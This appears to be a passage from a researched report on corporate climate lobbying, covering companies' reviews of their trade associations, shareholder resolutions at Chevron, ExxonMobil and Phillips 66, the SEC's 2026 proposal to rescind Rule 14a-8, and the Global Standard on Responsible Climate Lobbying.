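A company that compares only general statements about the Paris Agreement will find few conflicts. BP found 26 associations aligned with the agreement's goals, four with no position and none opposed. The three associations it left were all among the four with no position. Conflicts appeared only when BP looked at carbon pricing (two associations opposed, two partially aligned) and emissions (one opposed, three partially aligned).

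BP had graded API as aligned on the Paris Agreement because API said it supported the agreement's aims. Total also considered which politicians API was helping in elections, and objected to that support.

A company can grade two associations differently even when they take the same position. API and the Western Energy Alliance both opposed direct federal regulation of methane, which BP said it supported. BP graded the alliance "not aligned" on the issue but graded API "partially aligned", citing API's voluntary programme for cutting methane. API had intended that programme partly to head off regulation. BP also had seats on API's board and executive committee, but none at the alliance.

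In 2019 Shell described API even more favorably, writing that both wanted to reform the federal methane rules rather than repeal them, and that their positions had converged. That could be true while API still opposed limits on methane itself, but readers of Shell's review would not have learned that the two disagreed on this central question.

The more basic problem is that these companies compared their associations' positions with their own. If a company and its association oppose the same climate policy, the review will record agreement. BP correctly wrote that it and WSPA had been aligned on Washington's carbon fee in 2018, since both had campaigned against it. An investor who wants to know whether an association supports the Paris Agreement needs its positions compared with a policy benchmark that the company did not write.

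### A worked case: Toyota

Toyota published its first review in December 2021, covering four associations: the Japanese and European carmakers' groups, the US Alliance for Automotive Innovation, and Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. The company compared them with six high-level positions on subjects such as the Paris Agreement, carbon neutrality and renewable energy, and found no conflicts.

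InfluenceMap's *Detailed assessment of Toyota Motor's corporate industry association review* (2022) gave the review 36 out of 100. By InfluenceMap's count, Toyota probably belonged to eight associations whose lobbying was misaligned with the Paris Agreement and five more that were potentially misaligned.

Toyota had left out nine of those 13 associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers. It had examined and passed the other four. Toyota and InfluenceMap judged these four differently because they compared different things. Toyota credited the European carmakers' group with supporting the EU's emissions trading system, but did not mention that in November 2021 the group had opposed an EU proposal to cut the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars and vans to zero by 2035. Keidanren had opposed both carbon taxes and emissions trading at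 a Japanese ministry hearing that April, and InfluenceMap found that Toyota had not fully reported this either.

InfluenceMap's count depends on its own scoring judgements, some of which FuelsEurope disputed. Toyota may also have had nothing to report by its own standard. It had not stated a position on the 2035 proposal, and because it sells many hybrids, it could well have agreed with its association. In that case the review would have been correct to find no conflict, but investors could not have learned from it whether Toyota or the association supported the policy.

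### Leaving or staying

Companies that stay usually argue that associations do valuable work unrelated to climate. BP gives the example of an international producers' association that analysed 1,484 fatal incidents and wrote safety rules that it estimated could have prevented around 70% of the deaths. European oil companies have similarly defended their membership of API on the grounds that it writes operating and safety standards. This is a good reason for such associations to exist, but a weaker reason for any particular company to stay in API, since non-members can generally still use a standard-setting body's published standards.

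The other argument is that a member can change an association from within. Shell's *Industry Associations Climate Review 2021* (2021) found some misalignment with seven associations, including API and the US Chamber. Shell stayed in both because it thought their positions were changing and that it could do more good as a member. Leaving can also strengthen the members who oppose climate policy. If four of an association's ten members want a carbon price and two of them leave, support among members falls from 40% to 25%.

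Critics reply that the members' money and names support the lobbying in the meantime. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Shell Must Leave American Petroleum Institute* (2021) quoted its science policy director, Peter Frumhoff, as saying that no company could take climate change seriously while remaining in API. BP's experience at WSPA supports the critics. BP had a seat on the board, but most members twice chose not to pursue a carbon pricing bill that BP supported. But after leaving, BP had no state-level oil association in the region, which it said might hurt it on other issues.

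There is some evidence that associations changed their positions, but little that members' exits were the cause. AFPM revised its climate policy in 2019, the year Shell and Total left. BP, which had helped with the revision as a member, called the changes significant but still found no subject on which it and AFPM fully agreed. BP became the third oil company to leave over climate policy, according to CEO Update's *BP cites climate change in exiting three oil industry groups*. API endorsed direct regulation of methane two months after Total left API. But Joe Biden had become president in between, and both BP and Shell had argued for such regulation as members, so nobody can say how much Total's exit contributed.

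The US Chamber of Commerce was arguing against the Paris Agreement in 2017, but by 2019 it supported US participation, with BHP, BP and Shell all still members. The members who stayed may have helped to change its stated position, but they did not bring its lobbying into line with the agreement. InfluenceMap still rated that lobbying as misaligned in August 2025.

Some companies tried measures short of leaving. BHP suspended its membership of the Queensland Resources Council in 2020 after the council ran advertisements urging people to "Vote Greens Last". General Motors said it had not paid for campaigns by the US Chamber and the Business Roundtable against the Build Back Better Act, a large US spending bill with climate provisions. Shell also joined other coalitions, including a 2016 campaign to limit EU subsidies for polluting power stations, an issue its associations did not usually work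 on. The EU agreed on a limit two years later, though Shell's part in that is unknown.

Most of the exits were from groups the companies could easily do without, such as a coal association that mainly provided information and a regional group in states that BP was leaving. Total's departure from API is the clearest exception. BP said it would leave associations whose views it could not reconcile with its own, but that it was open to working with them again. It is unclear whether any of the companies has since rejoined a group it left.

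Staying is therefore most defensible when a member pays a large share of the association's income, names the lobbying that must stop, and sets a deadline after which it will reconsider its membership. BHP did all three with the Minerals Council. In its 2019 review, Shell promised to monitor API and to reassess its membership if necessary, but set no deadline. Two years later, Shell still found some misalignment and remained a member.

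### Reviews in 2025 and 2026

Companies still publish reviews, and the best are much more detailed than the early ones. InfluenceMap's *GE Vernova Disclosure Scorecard* (2025) describes current practice at several companies. Rio Tinto published a review every year from 2018 to 2024, and Shell publishes one every two years with an update in between. Iberdrola, a Spanish utility, gives associations 12 months to produce a credible plan before it criticises them in public, asks them to stop lobbying on the issue, or leaves.

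The household goods company Unilever assessed 27 trade associations against its own positions and what the IPCC says is needed to keep warming below 1.5°C. Unilever does not expect an association to support every climate law, but it expects any association that opposes one to help find an alternative that would cut emissions at least as much. This is a sensible way to distinguish objections to a particular policy from opposition to cutting emissions. Unilever identified one misaligned association, the Tennessee Chamber of Commerce & Industry, and said it would tell the group in writing that its positions did not reflect Unilever's.

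InfluenceMap says Unilever is the only company to have acted on every conflict with its associations. However, InfluenceMap checks companies' findings against its own database, according to its *Assessment of Corporate Climate Policy Engagement Disclosures* (2024), and Unilever's review linked to the profiles in that database. A company that relies on InfluenceMap's ratings will score better than one that disagrees with them for good reasons.

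Some reviews are still weak. GE Vernova, which makes turbines and other power equipment, assessed three associations in June 2025 and found all three, including the US Chamber, aligned. InfluenceMap gave the review 3 points out of 14. Companies have criticised their associations, but InfluenceMap found that none had ever identified a conflict between its own direct lobbying and the 1.5°C goal. A few, such as Danone, seemed to have no such conflict.

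BP has scaled back its reviews of trade associations. In 2026 the newest association report listed on BP's *Policy and advocacy* page was a progress update from March 2023. BP says that in 2025 it reviewed only memberships costing $100,000 or more, looking for significant misalignments with its own positions or a lack of influence on relevant policy. This threshold saves work but excludes cheaper memberships, which can still lend BP's name to aggressive campaigns. BP has also turned back towards oil and gas, so it may find fewer conflicts with its associations even if none of them has changed.

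## Shareholder resolutions and investor coalitions

Shareholders pressed companies to review their trade associations mainly through resolutions, which are proposals that shareholders vote on, usually at the annual meeting. In 2020 and 2021, resolutions on climate lobbying won majorities at several large US companies. Support has since fallen sharply, and in September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, proposed abolishing the rule that most US resolutions rely on.

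### How a resolution works

Rule 14a-8, which the SEC first adopted in 1942, requires a listed company to include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on. A shareholder qualifies by holding at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* explains that the filer does not have to prepare and distribute separate voting materials. A small religious order can therefore put a proposal to all the shareholders of a major oil company.

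Most US resolutions are advisory. Under state law, the board generally runs the company, so a resolution ordering it to stop lobbying against a bill might be invalid. The SEC has long assumed that a proposal worded as a recommendation is proper unless the company shows otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Chairman Atkins Casts Doubt on the Validity of Precatory Shareholder Proposals*. Filers therefore make requests, most often for a report.

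A majority vote for an advisory resolution creates no legal duty, but boards rarely ignore one. *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) notes that companies can feel pressure to take even non-binding votes seriously. Part of the pressure comes from proxy advisers, firms that advise investment funds on how to vote. The two largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, may recommend voting against directors who fail to respond to a majority vote, though the board can still decide what counts as a response.

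Many resolutions never reach a vote. A company that wants to avoid publicity can offer the filer a commitment, such as a review of its trade associations, if the filer withdraws the proposal. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) counted 32 US proposals on lobbying in 2025, of which only eight went to a vote. Companies will have excluded some of the others on legal grounds, so fewer than 24 ended in deals.

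Filers also need enough support to be able to resubmit a resolution, so one that loses badly can still be useful to them, but only for a year or two. If shareholders voted on a similar proposal recently, a company can exclude a new one unless the last vote reached 5% on the first attempt, 15% on the second, or 25% after that.

### Why diversified investors object

Investors who object to oil companies' lobbying against climate laws usually rely on the universal-owner argument. A large pension fund owns shares in almost every listed company, including the farming companies, insurers and manufacturers that climate change harms. When an oil company delays a costly climate law, the fund may lose several times more on its other holdings than the oil company gains.

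Suppose a law would cost an oil company $1 billion but save other listed companies $50 billion, and the oil company's lobbying makes the law 5 percentage points more likely to fail. The lobbying is worth $50 million to the oil company and costs the others $2.5 billion. A fund that owns 1% of every company gains $500,000 from the lobbying and loses $25 million. These figures are invented, but investors have made the same argument in general terms. Sullivan, Black and colleagues write that delays in climate policy expose portfolios to weather damage and to the risk of sudden policy changes later. In March 2022 the investors behind the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying said that obstructive lobbying ran counter to their interests (Jessop, 2022, *Investors launch global standard for corporate climate lobbying*). Members of the investor groups supporting the standard managed $130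 trillion, though many never took a position on a particular company's lobbying.

One legal objection is that directors owe duties to their own company and its shareholders, not to those shareholders' other investments. An employee whose savings are all in Chevron shares gains nothing when Chevron gives up profit to protect an insurer. In 2024 a Delaware court dismissed a claim by the shareholder activist James McRitchie that Meta's directors should have considered the portfolios of its diversified investors. The ruling limits what directors must do, but it doesn't stop a diversified fund from voting in its own interests.

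By this argument, a universal owner should want stricter climate policy than an oil company does but weaker policy than society needs, because much of the damage falls on people who own no shares, or will come decades after today's fund managers retire. Leippold and colleagues found that companies that lobbied against climate policy had higher share returns from 2010 on. That does not refute the argument, under which one company can gain while the rest of a portfolio loses.

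The more practical objection is that campaigning costs money and every other investor shares the benefit. In the example, a campaign with a one-in-ten chance of stopping the lobbying would be worth about $2.45 million to the fund that owns 1% of the market. It would be worth only $24,500 to a fund that owns 0.01%, which would not pay for much of an analyst's time. Small funds therefore have good reason to share the work or leave it to others.

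### From BHP to ExxonMobil

Early campaigns on trade associations began outside the United States. In Australia, shareholders need 5% of the votes or the support of 100 shareholders to file a resolution. Advisory resolutions have no standing there on their own, so filers usually attach their request to a proposed amendment to the company's constitution, which needs 75% of the vote to pass. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility, a campaign group, used this method at BHP in 2017. The resolution failed by a wide margin, but BHP had already agreed to publish the review it released that December. In Europe, investors relied more on private talks, such as those the Church of England Pensions Board led with Shell before the company's 2019 review.

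Investors launched Climate Action 100+ in December 2017. One or two members lead the talks with each company on behalf of the rest. The coalition doesn't file resolutions, but its members do, and it flags those resolutions to other investors.

The coalition's members won their first US majority on climate lobbying at Chevron in May 2020. NS Energy reported that BNP Paribas had brought the proposal, which asked for a report on whether the company's lobbying matched the Paris goals. Chevron argued in its *2020 Proxy Statement* (2020) that such a report would be "duplicative" because the company already disclosed extensive information about its lobbying. The proposal won 53.5% of the vote, according to Chevron's *Form 8-K* (2020). A proposal at the same meeting for a report on lobbying in general won only 28.6%, so investors evidently treated climate lobbying differently from the rest of Chevron's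 lobbying.

The majority depended on Chevron's practice of excluding abstentions. Holders of 97.5 million shares abstained, and support would have been 49.3% had the company counted those shares.

A year later ExxonMobil's shareholders approved reports on both subjects. The table gives the companies' own figures, all of which exclude abstentions.

| Annual meeting | Subject of the report requested | Votes in favour |
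|---|---|---|
| Chevron, 2020 | Climate lobbying | 53.5% |
| Chevron, 2020 | Lobbying in general | 28.6% |
| Chevron, 2021 | Lobbying in general | 47.9% |
| ExxonMobil, 2021 | Climate lobbying | 64.2% |
| ExxonMobil, 2021 | Lobbying in general | 56.1% |

ExxonMobil's shareholders also elected three directors nominated by a small hedge fund, Engine No. 1, over the company's own candidates, according to ExxonMobil's *Form 8-K/A* (2021). Unlike the two resolutions, that result was binding. But Engine No. 1 had campaigned mainly on ExxonMobil's strategy and financial returns, so the election was not a vote on lobbying. The same spring, resolutions on climate lobbying also won majorities at Delta, United Airlines and the railway Norfolk Southern.

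Chevron published a climate lobbying report in December 2020. Wespath, which invests pensions for the United Methodist Church, was not satisfied and later urged shareholders to vote against two Chevron directors for failing to oversee the company's climate lobbying. PRI's *Director vote at Chevron Corporation* shows that the two still won 97.4% and 93.7% of the vote, so investors who had been willing to ask for a report were unwilling to remove directors over their oversight of lobbying.

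ExxonMobil announced after the 2021 meeting that its board would reconsider both lobbying proposals. A month later Channel 4 News broadcast the recording of the company's lobbyist Keith McCoy. The Climate Leadership Council, a group that campaigns for a carbon tax, then suspended ExxonMobil's membership. Investors refiled the climate lobbying resolution. They wrote in their supporting statement, reproduced in PRI's *Paris-Aligned Climate Lobbying at EXXONMOBIL CORPORATION*, that the board had assured them the company's lobbying matched its public positions "without exception", and they wanted independent directors to check this.

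### Phillips 66 after the vote

The refiner Phillips 66 is a fuller example of what can happen after a successful resolution. In 2021 the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS and the Presbyterian Church asked the company's board to report within a year on whether its lobbying, including through trade associations, was consistent with keeping warming well below 2°C. SHARE, a Canadian co-filer, was making the request for the second year in a row, according to Story and Couturier-Tanoh.

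The board opposed the resolution, but it passed on 12 May. Sources give different figures for the level of support. Climate Action 100+'s *Phillips 66 increases ambition of GHG emissions reduction targets* gives 64%, PRI's *Report on corporate climate lobbying in line with Paris Agreement* gives 62.49%, and Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Phillips 66 to make carbon cutting targets, climate lobbying report* (2021) gives 52%, citing a company filing. Quantum's figure for another resolution at the same meeting is also lower than Climate Action 100+'s by a similar proportion, at two-thirds rather than 80%. The figures probably differ because the sources used different share counts to calculate percentages for the same votes.

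That October, Phillips 66 published a Lobbying Activities Report. The company told investors in an email, included in its *Form 8-K* (2021), that it believed the report implemented the shareholders' request.

Investors disagreed, and after Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022, they filed another resolution. They complained that the report listed the trade associations' stated positions on climate change but left out lobbying on climate bills and rules. Without that information, the report couldn't serve its purpose of revealing gaps between stated positions and lobbying. PRI's *Paris-Aligned Climate Lobbying at PHILLIPS 66* reproduces the investors' statement, which also cited InfluenceMap's rating of the company in its second-lowest band. The filers later withdrew the resolution. Withdrawal often means that a company has promised something, but PRI's record gives no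 terms.

In a lobbying disclosure for the third quarter of 2024, Phillips 66 reported lobbying on federal greenhouse gas standards for heavy vehicles but did not disclose a clear position, according to InfluenceMap's *Phillips 66 Disclosure Scorecard*. Three years after the company published its report, investors still could not tell from its disclosures whether it supported or opposed one of the main US climate rules affecting its products. There is little sign that the vote changed the company's lobbying, though this does not prove that the lobbying stayed the same.

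Shareholders could also press Phillips 66 by voting against its directors. Majority Action, a campaign group, recommended votes against several of them, partly because of the company's "general opposition to U.S. federal and state climate policy". PRI's *Director votes* shows that one of those directors, Gregory Hayes, received 97% of the vote.

### Investors retreat

Fourteen environmental resolutions passed at US companies in 2022 and none in 2025, according to *Investor support for climate action plummets in the U.S.* by Follow This, a Dutch group that files climate resolutions. The group puts average support at 18% in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Morrison (2026), summarising research by Glass Lewis, reports a steeper fall for resolutions on climate reporting, from an average of 37% in 2022 to 9% in 2025. A resolution with 9% support can return once, but it would then need 15% to return a second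 time.

Filers prefer to blame political pressure. Republican politicians accused fund managers of using other people's savings to pursue climate goals, and several Republican-led states sued the managers. Mondaq's *No environmental shareholder resolutions passed during 2025 proxy season* adds that Texas restricted proxy advisers' guidance, that ISS and Glass Lewis challenged the restrictions in court, and that ISS supported no environmental proposals in 2025.

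Glass Lewis also gives a less political reason: many companies had already adopted the practices that earlier resolutions asked for. Phillips 66, for example, set emissions targets after the 2021 resolution won 80% by the coalition's count. PRI's *Adopt GHG reduction targets at PHILLIPS 66* records that a further resolution on targets won only 36.16% the next year, before most of the political attacks on fund managers had taken effect. Earlier adoption explains less about the votes on lobbying, because investors were still complaining that companies' first lobbying reports omitted the main subject. Political attacks and earlier adoption had probably both reduced support by 2025, but the published averages cannot separate their effects.

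In February 2024, JPMorgan Asset Management, State Street's investment arm and the bond manager PIMCO left Climate Action 100+, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. The coalition had just begun asking members to press companies to carry out climate plans as well as disclose them. State Street said the new requirements conflicted with its independence in voting and in its dealings with companies.

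Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee called the coalition part of a "climate cartel". In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the firms had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce coal production and raise prices. The antitrust theory and the universal-owner argument both assume that investors who own a whole industry can persuade its companies to act against their individual interests. If investors did coordinate a cut in output across an industry, consumers would have a reasonable complaint. A request for a lobbying report is much harder to fit into that theory, because a company can publish the report without producing less coal or oil.

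In January 2024 ExxonMobil sued the Dutch group Follow This and the US investment firm Arjuna Capital to keep their proposal on emissions targets off its ballot. The two withdrew the proposal within weeks, but ExxonMobil continued the suit. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the claim against Follow This because his court had no jurisdiction over it, then dismissed the rest in June after Arjuna promised not to file such proposals again. ExxonMobil obtained no ruling that the proposal was improper, but it showed that small investors who file resolutions risk being sued.

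### New rules and the 2026 season

In February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, SEC staff withdrew guidance that had favoured filers of shareholder resolutions. They also revised their view of which large investors could use a short form to disclose their holdings. A fund that presses a company too hard may now have to use a longer form, meant for investors who seek to influence control of the company. Zepralka and colleagues report that many index fund managers changed how they talk to companies as a result.

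Until November 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal usually asked the SEC's staff whether they agreed that it had legal grounds. That month the staff stopped giving substantive answers to nearly all such requests, citing a backlog from that autumn's government shutdown. Companies could then decide for themselves whether to exclude a proposal, at the risk of a lawsuit. Few seem to have abused this freedom. Zepralka and colleagues found no material rise in the rate of exclusion, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, noted that investors had filed only six lawsuits, according to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

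Investors nevertheless filed far fewer resolutions in 2026. Zepralka and colleagues estimated in June that the total had fallen from 951 to about 789, and Ahmadi's *2026 Proxy Season* puts it at the lowest level in a decade. Environmental resolutions fell from 138 to 97, and none that had reached a vote passed. Investors filed only five resolutions on lobbying, down from 32 the year before. Three went to a vote, with median support of about 15%.

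The evidence for a collapse is mixed. ISS-Corporate's *Governance Proposals Dominate the 2026 Proxy Season* reports that average support for environmental resolutions rose in 2026, perhaps because filers dropped weaker proposals. Resolutions on political contributions, which nearly all asked for disclosure, had median support of 35%. All 14 that had gone to a vote by June failed, whereas shareholders passed six of 16 in 2025. A large minority of investors therefore still want companies to disclose their political spending, even when they won't vote for a climate resolution.

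On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. SEC (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency and intrudes on state law. The rule has existed for more than 80 years, but National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8* quotes the agency as saying that "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority". A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) calls the SEC's rationale "startling" and expects that a court would have to settle the question.

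Without the rule, a company would have to print a proposal only if state law or its own bylaws required it. Other filers could still raise a permissible proposal at the meeting, but they would have to send out their own voting materials. Many shareholders sign a proxy that lets management vote on their behalf. A second change would make it harder for these filers to win votes by letting management use those proxies to vote on a proposal it had left off the ballot, unless the shareholder ticked a box to forbid it. The votes of shareholders who did not notice the box would usually go to the board.

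States would then matter much more. Since 2025 Texas has let listed companies based there restrict proposals to investors who own $1 million of shares or 3% of the company. ExxonMobil's shareholders approved its move from New Jersey to Texas in 2026, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026). *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports that investors warn of a "race to the bottom" between states because of moves like this.

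Public comments on the SEC's proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8 closed on 20 November. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) considers approval likely, because Republican presidents appointed all the current commissioners, but expects legal challenges. The rule was still in force in early December 2026, though McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026) warns that a final vote could come before the 2027 proxy season.

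### Whose interests the votes serve

Critics argue that a few activists use resolutions to pursue political aims at other shareholders' expense. Atkins has said that environmental and social proposals consume managers' time and often concern "issues not material to the company's business", the news site ESG Dive reported. According to Mondaq's *The SEC's Proposals For The Rescission Of Rule 14a-8 And Other Changes*, the SEC similarly argues that filers use the threat of a vote to extract concessions on matters that most shareholders do not care about, and that the low votes confirm this lack of interest. Commitments that companies make in return for a resolution's withdrawal are especially open to this criticism, since the other shareholders never vote on them.

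The rule costs companies little. McRitchie cites the SEC's estimate that rescinding it would save them about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, and objects that the agency put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. His evidence of benefits includes research linking the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in share price. The finding concerns matters such as how shareholders elect directors, so it is not evidence that climate lobbying reports make companies more valuable.

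Supporters also argue that shareholder proposals are better for companies than the alternative, a campaign to replace directors. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Suspicion of Shareholder Proposals Hurts Corporate Democracy* describes proposals as a cheaper and more precise way to raise a concern. This is persuasive in theory, but the votes at Chevron and Phillips 66 suggest that, without proposals, most investors would not turn to replacing directors.

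Both sides use the rule for political ends. Opponents of corporate environmental and social programmes filed about a fifth of the proposals that shareholders voted on in 2026, by Zepralka and colleagues' count, and none passed. The vote filters out most causes that other owners reject. Proposals for lobbying reports passed at Chevron and ExxonMobil, although the filers held a small fraction of the shares and needed many other investors to agree. Fund managers cast most of those votes without asking the savers whose money they manage, which a critic could object to, but the same managers also elect the board and approve executives' pay.

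The case against shareholder votes is weaker when they concern lobbying rather than emissions targets. Shareholders who vote for a target are telling managers how to run the business, which managers probably understand better than a pension fund does. Shareholders who vote for a lobbying report are asking what managers seek from governments with the company's money, and they need that information whether they want the company to support climate policy or fight it.

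## Voluntary standards for climate lobbying

Phillips 66 and its investors disagreed over whether its October 2021 report had given shareholders what they voted for. Investor groups in Europe and the United States had each published expectations for climate lobbying by then, but they had no common list to check a report against. Five months later, investors launched a common list of 14 indicators, the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying. No law requires companies to meet any of them.

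### How investors wrote the Standard

Three investors started the project: the Swedish pension fund AP7, BNP Paribas Asset Management and the Church of England Pensions Board. Chronos Sustainability, a consultancy run by Rory Sullivan, supported them, and InfluenceMap was among the advisers. The first public consultation took place in the third quarter of 2020, and a second followed on a draft of the indicators, according to Chronos Sustainability's *Responsible climate change lobbying*. Together they drew more than 220 responses from investors, companies and others in 19 countries, according to the Church of England's *New global standard on responsible climate lobbying*.

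The respondents disagreed about trade associations. Sullivan told ESG Investor that investors and civil society groups were worried about them, while companies considered them much less influential. He suspected that some companies were playing down the associations' influence. The companies' view evidently didn't prevail, because half of the final indicators deal with associations or other indirect lobbying.

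Sullivan also said that the Standard was the first to measure climate lobbying against a target, the 1.5°C limit. Earlier guidance mostly covered whether a company was open about its lobbying and whether the lobbying matched its own beliefs. A company that openly opposed climate policy and lobbied accordingly could have met that guidance, but it would fail the Standard.

### The 14 indicators

ESG Today's *Investor Group Launches Standard to Assess and Guide Corporate Climate Lobbying* lists policy and commitment, governance, action and disclosure among the Standard's categories. *Leading Lobbying Practices to Drive 1.5°C Policy Action* (Hodgson and Rembert, 2022), a guide for a US group of religious and other investors, summarises each indicator. The table shortens these summaries and sorts them by subject.

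| Category | What a company should do (indicator number) |
|---|---|
| Policy and commitment | Commit publicly to lobbying in line with the Paris Agreement (1); apply this to the whole business worldwide (2); extend it to indirect lobbying (3) |
| Governance | Make the board responsible for oversight (4) and a senior manager responsible for operations (5); review all climate lobbying every year (6); set up a process for consulting stakeholders (7) |
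| Action | Address conflicts between associations' lobbying and the Paris goals (8); lobby for policies that serve those goals (11) |
| Disclosure | Publish a detailed annual review (9); report what it did about conflicts (10); name the groups it supports that lobby on climate (12), with the fees it pays and the roles it holds (13); assess what its positive lobbying achieved (14) |

Only indicators 8 and 11 directly call for anyone to change what they ask governments to do. A company could meet the other twelve on paper without withdrawing any of its letters opposing climate policy.

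Hodgson and Rembert examined the disclosures of more than 70 companies and found that none fully met indicator 2, although they thought it one of the easiest to fix. Companies promised to lobby in line with the Paris Agreement without stating whether the promise covered subsidiaries and joint ventures. Many US multinationals reported only on their US lobbying. A company could therefore support a climate law in one country and oppose a similar law in another without contradicting its report.

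It is also unclear how far the Standard covers advertising. Hodgson and Rembert think it plainly covers it, but Sullivan told ESG Investor that a later stage of the Standard could include efforts to shape the wider public debate. A company that left a large advertising campaign out of its review could cite Sullivan in its defence.

Companies asked investors how to tell whether an association opposes climate action or merely objects to a particular law. Investors answered that a company should look at the association's record as well as its statements. They cited the US Chamber of Commerce, which had consistently opposed major climate policies over five years. This test is sensible, but it needs several years of evidence, which won't be available for a new association or a new subject.

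### Comply or explain

Dawson reports in *Global standard on responsible climate lobbying launches* that the indicators apply on a "comply or explain" basis. A company either meets an indicator or explains why it does not. For example, it might decline to publish the fees it pays to each association because it has promised to keep them confidential. Investors would then decide whether to accept that reason.

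This flexibility is useful in a standard meant for every industry and country, and it lets companies with an honest objection to the 1.5°C benchmark state it. But no one is responsible for judging whether an explanation is good enough, and a company that neither complies nor explains has broken no rule. Hodgson and Rembert found that stock phrases especially frustrated investors, such as the statement that a company does not always agree with its trade associations. Investors can't tell from that statement which association the company disagrees with or what it intends to do.

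### Two tests of disclosure

The investor coalition Climate Action 100+ relies on InfluenceMap to check what companies disclose. InfluenceMap rates each company's lobbying and also gives the company two ratings for disclosure. InfluenceMap's *Climate Action 100+ Target Companies and Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) defines the disclosure ratings.

The accuracy indicator measures how completely and truthfully a company reports its own climate lobbying and that of its associations. InfluenceMap compares the company's account with the public evidence in its own database. A company that publishes its letter in favour of one climate bill but omits its letter against another has given an inaccurate account, even if everything it published is true.

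The review indicator measures how well a company checks whether its own lobbying, or that of its associations, conflicts with the 1.5°C goal, and what it does about any conflict. A company that finds a serious conflict, admits it and sets out a plan to end it could in principle score well on this indicator while its lobbying rating is still poor.

Unilever is an example of how the two tests apply. In 2023 investors in the coalition raised Unilever's climate lobbying with the company, using the Standard as a guide. Unilever told them that an independent third party was already helping it review its associations, and it published the review of 27 associations in March 2024. To test accuracy, InfluenceMap has to compare what Unilever says about its own lobbying and each association's with the public record. The review test depends on how Unilever chose and graded the associations and what it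 did afterwards.

An update in early 2025 supplied some of that evidence. The number of associations with no misalignment had risen from 13 to 18, according to Climate Action 100+'s *Progress Update 2025* (2026), and several had moved away from obstructive positions. Unilever also reported its next steps for the associations that still concerned it. By May 2025, Unilever had the highest score in InfluenceMap's assessment of climate lobbying. Climate Action 100+ credits its investors with part of this progress, but the associations' other members, or a change in the politics of a particular bill, could also have shifted the associations' positions.

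In April 2026 Climate Action 100+ made InfluenceMap responsible for assessing all the lobbying measures in its benchmark. Another research group had previously assessed some of them. Climate Action 100+ (2026) expects the change to make the results more consistent, but it also makes them more dependent on one database. If InfluenceMap misjudges a trade association, the mistake can lower a member company's lobbying rating and also make the company's honest account of that association look inaccurate.

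### How many companies comply

In October 2025 the coalition published results for 164 of the world's largest corporate emitters. The percentages below come from Climate Action 100+ (2025).

| Subject of the test | Met the criteria | Partly met them | Did not meet them | Published no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lobbying itself | 2% | 74% | 23% | Not relevant |
| Accuracy of disclosure | 1% | 54% | 45% | Not relevant |
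| Quality of the review | 2% | 24% | 13% | 61% |

About 64 of the companies (39%) had published a review. In Europe, the share was 69%. A year earlier, InfluenceMap had counted 69 of 165 companies with improved processes for finding and addressing conflicts with their associations. If both counts used the same definition, the number fell slightly in 2025.

No figure from 2021 is directly comparable, because the coalition was still preparing to add the disclosure tests in 2023. But the number of companies publishing reviews has grown since 2021. About 40 large companies had done so by January 2022, Hodgson and Rembert knew of more than 60 by that December, and InfluenceMap had checked reviews from over 100 by July 2025. Yet the share of the coalition's target companies with a detailed and accurate account of their lobbying stayed at 1% from 2023 to 2025.

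An InfluenceMap analyst, quoted by Climate Action 100+ (2025), said that the quality of North American companies' climate lobbying disclosures fell by over 20% in 2025. American and Canadian companies also mentioned climate change less often in their other disclosures that year. Voluntary reporting seems to depend on political conditions, so investors can lose it just when companies have the most reason to change their lobbying.

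InfluenceMap's *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) is a wider study, with somewhat better results, of 450 companies that lobby on climate at least a little. Nearly three-quarters reported something about their direct lobbying, and 15% did so completely and accurately. Almost 90% disclosed little or nothing useful about their indirect lobbying. This poor disclosure of indirect lobbying probably explains much of the difference between the 15% here and the 1% above, since the coalition's accuracy test covers both kinds.

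### Better reports and better lobbying

Most companies that publish a review do not lobby in line with the Paris Agreement. Of the coalition's target companies, 39% had a review and only 2% fully met the criteria for lobbying, so at least 37%, or about 60 companies, had a review and lobbying that fell short. Most companies' lobbying was only partly misaligned, so this doesn't mean that all 60 were fighting climate policy. Still, an investor can learn very little about a company's lobbying from the fact that it has published a review.

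A company may also lobby well but report it incompletely, though this is rare. Even allowing for rounding, more companies met the criteria for lobbying than for accuracy, so at least one did so. Investors who looked only at disclosure would have underrated that company.

Good reporting and good lobbying may still be correlated, but that would not show that one causes the other. Most of the progress on reporting in 2024 seemed to come from companies that were already lobbying for science-aligned policy, according to InfluenceMap's Isabella Wolday-Myers, quoted in the group's *Climate Positive Investors Are Driving Progress on Corporate Policy Engagement*. These companies had the least to hide, while North American oil and gas companies, which had the most to change, barely took part in the review process.

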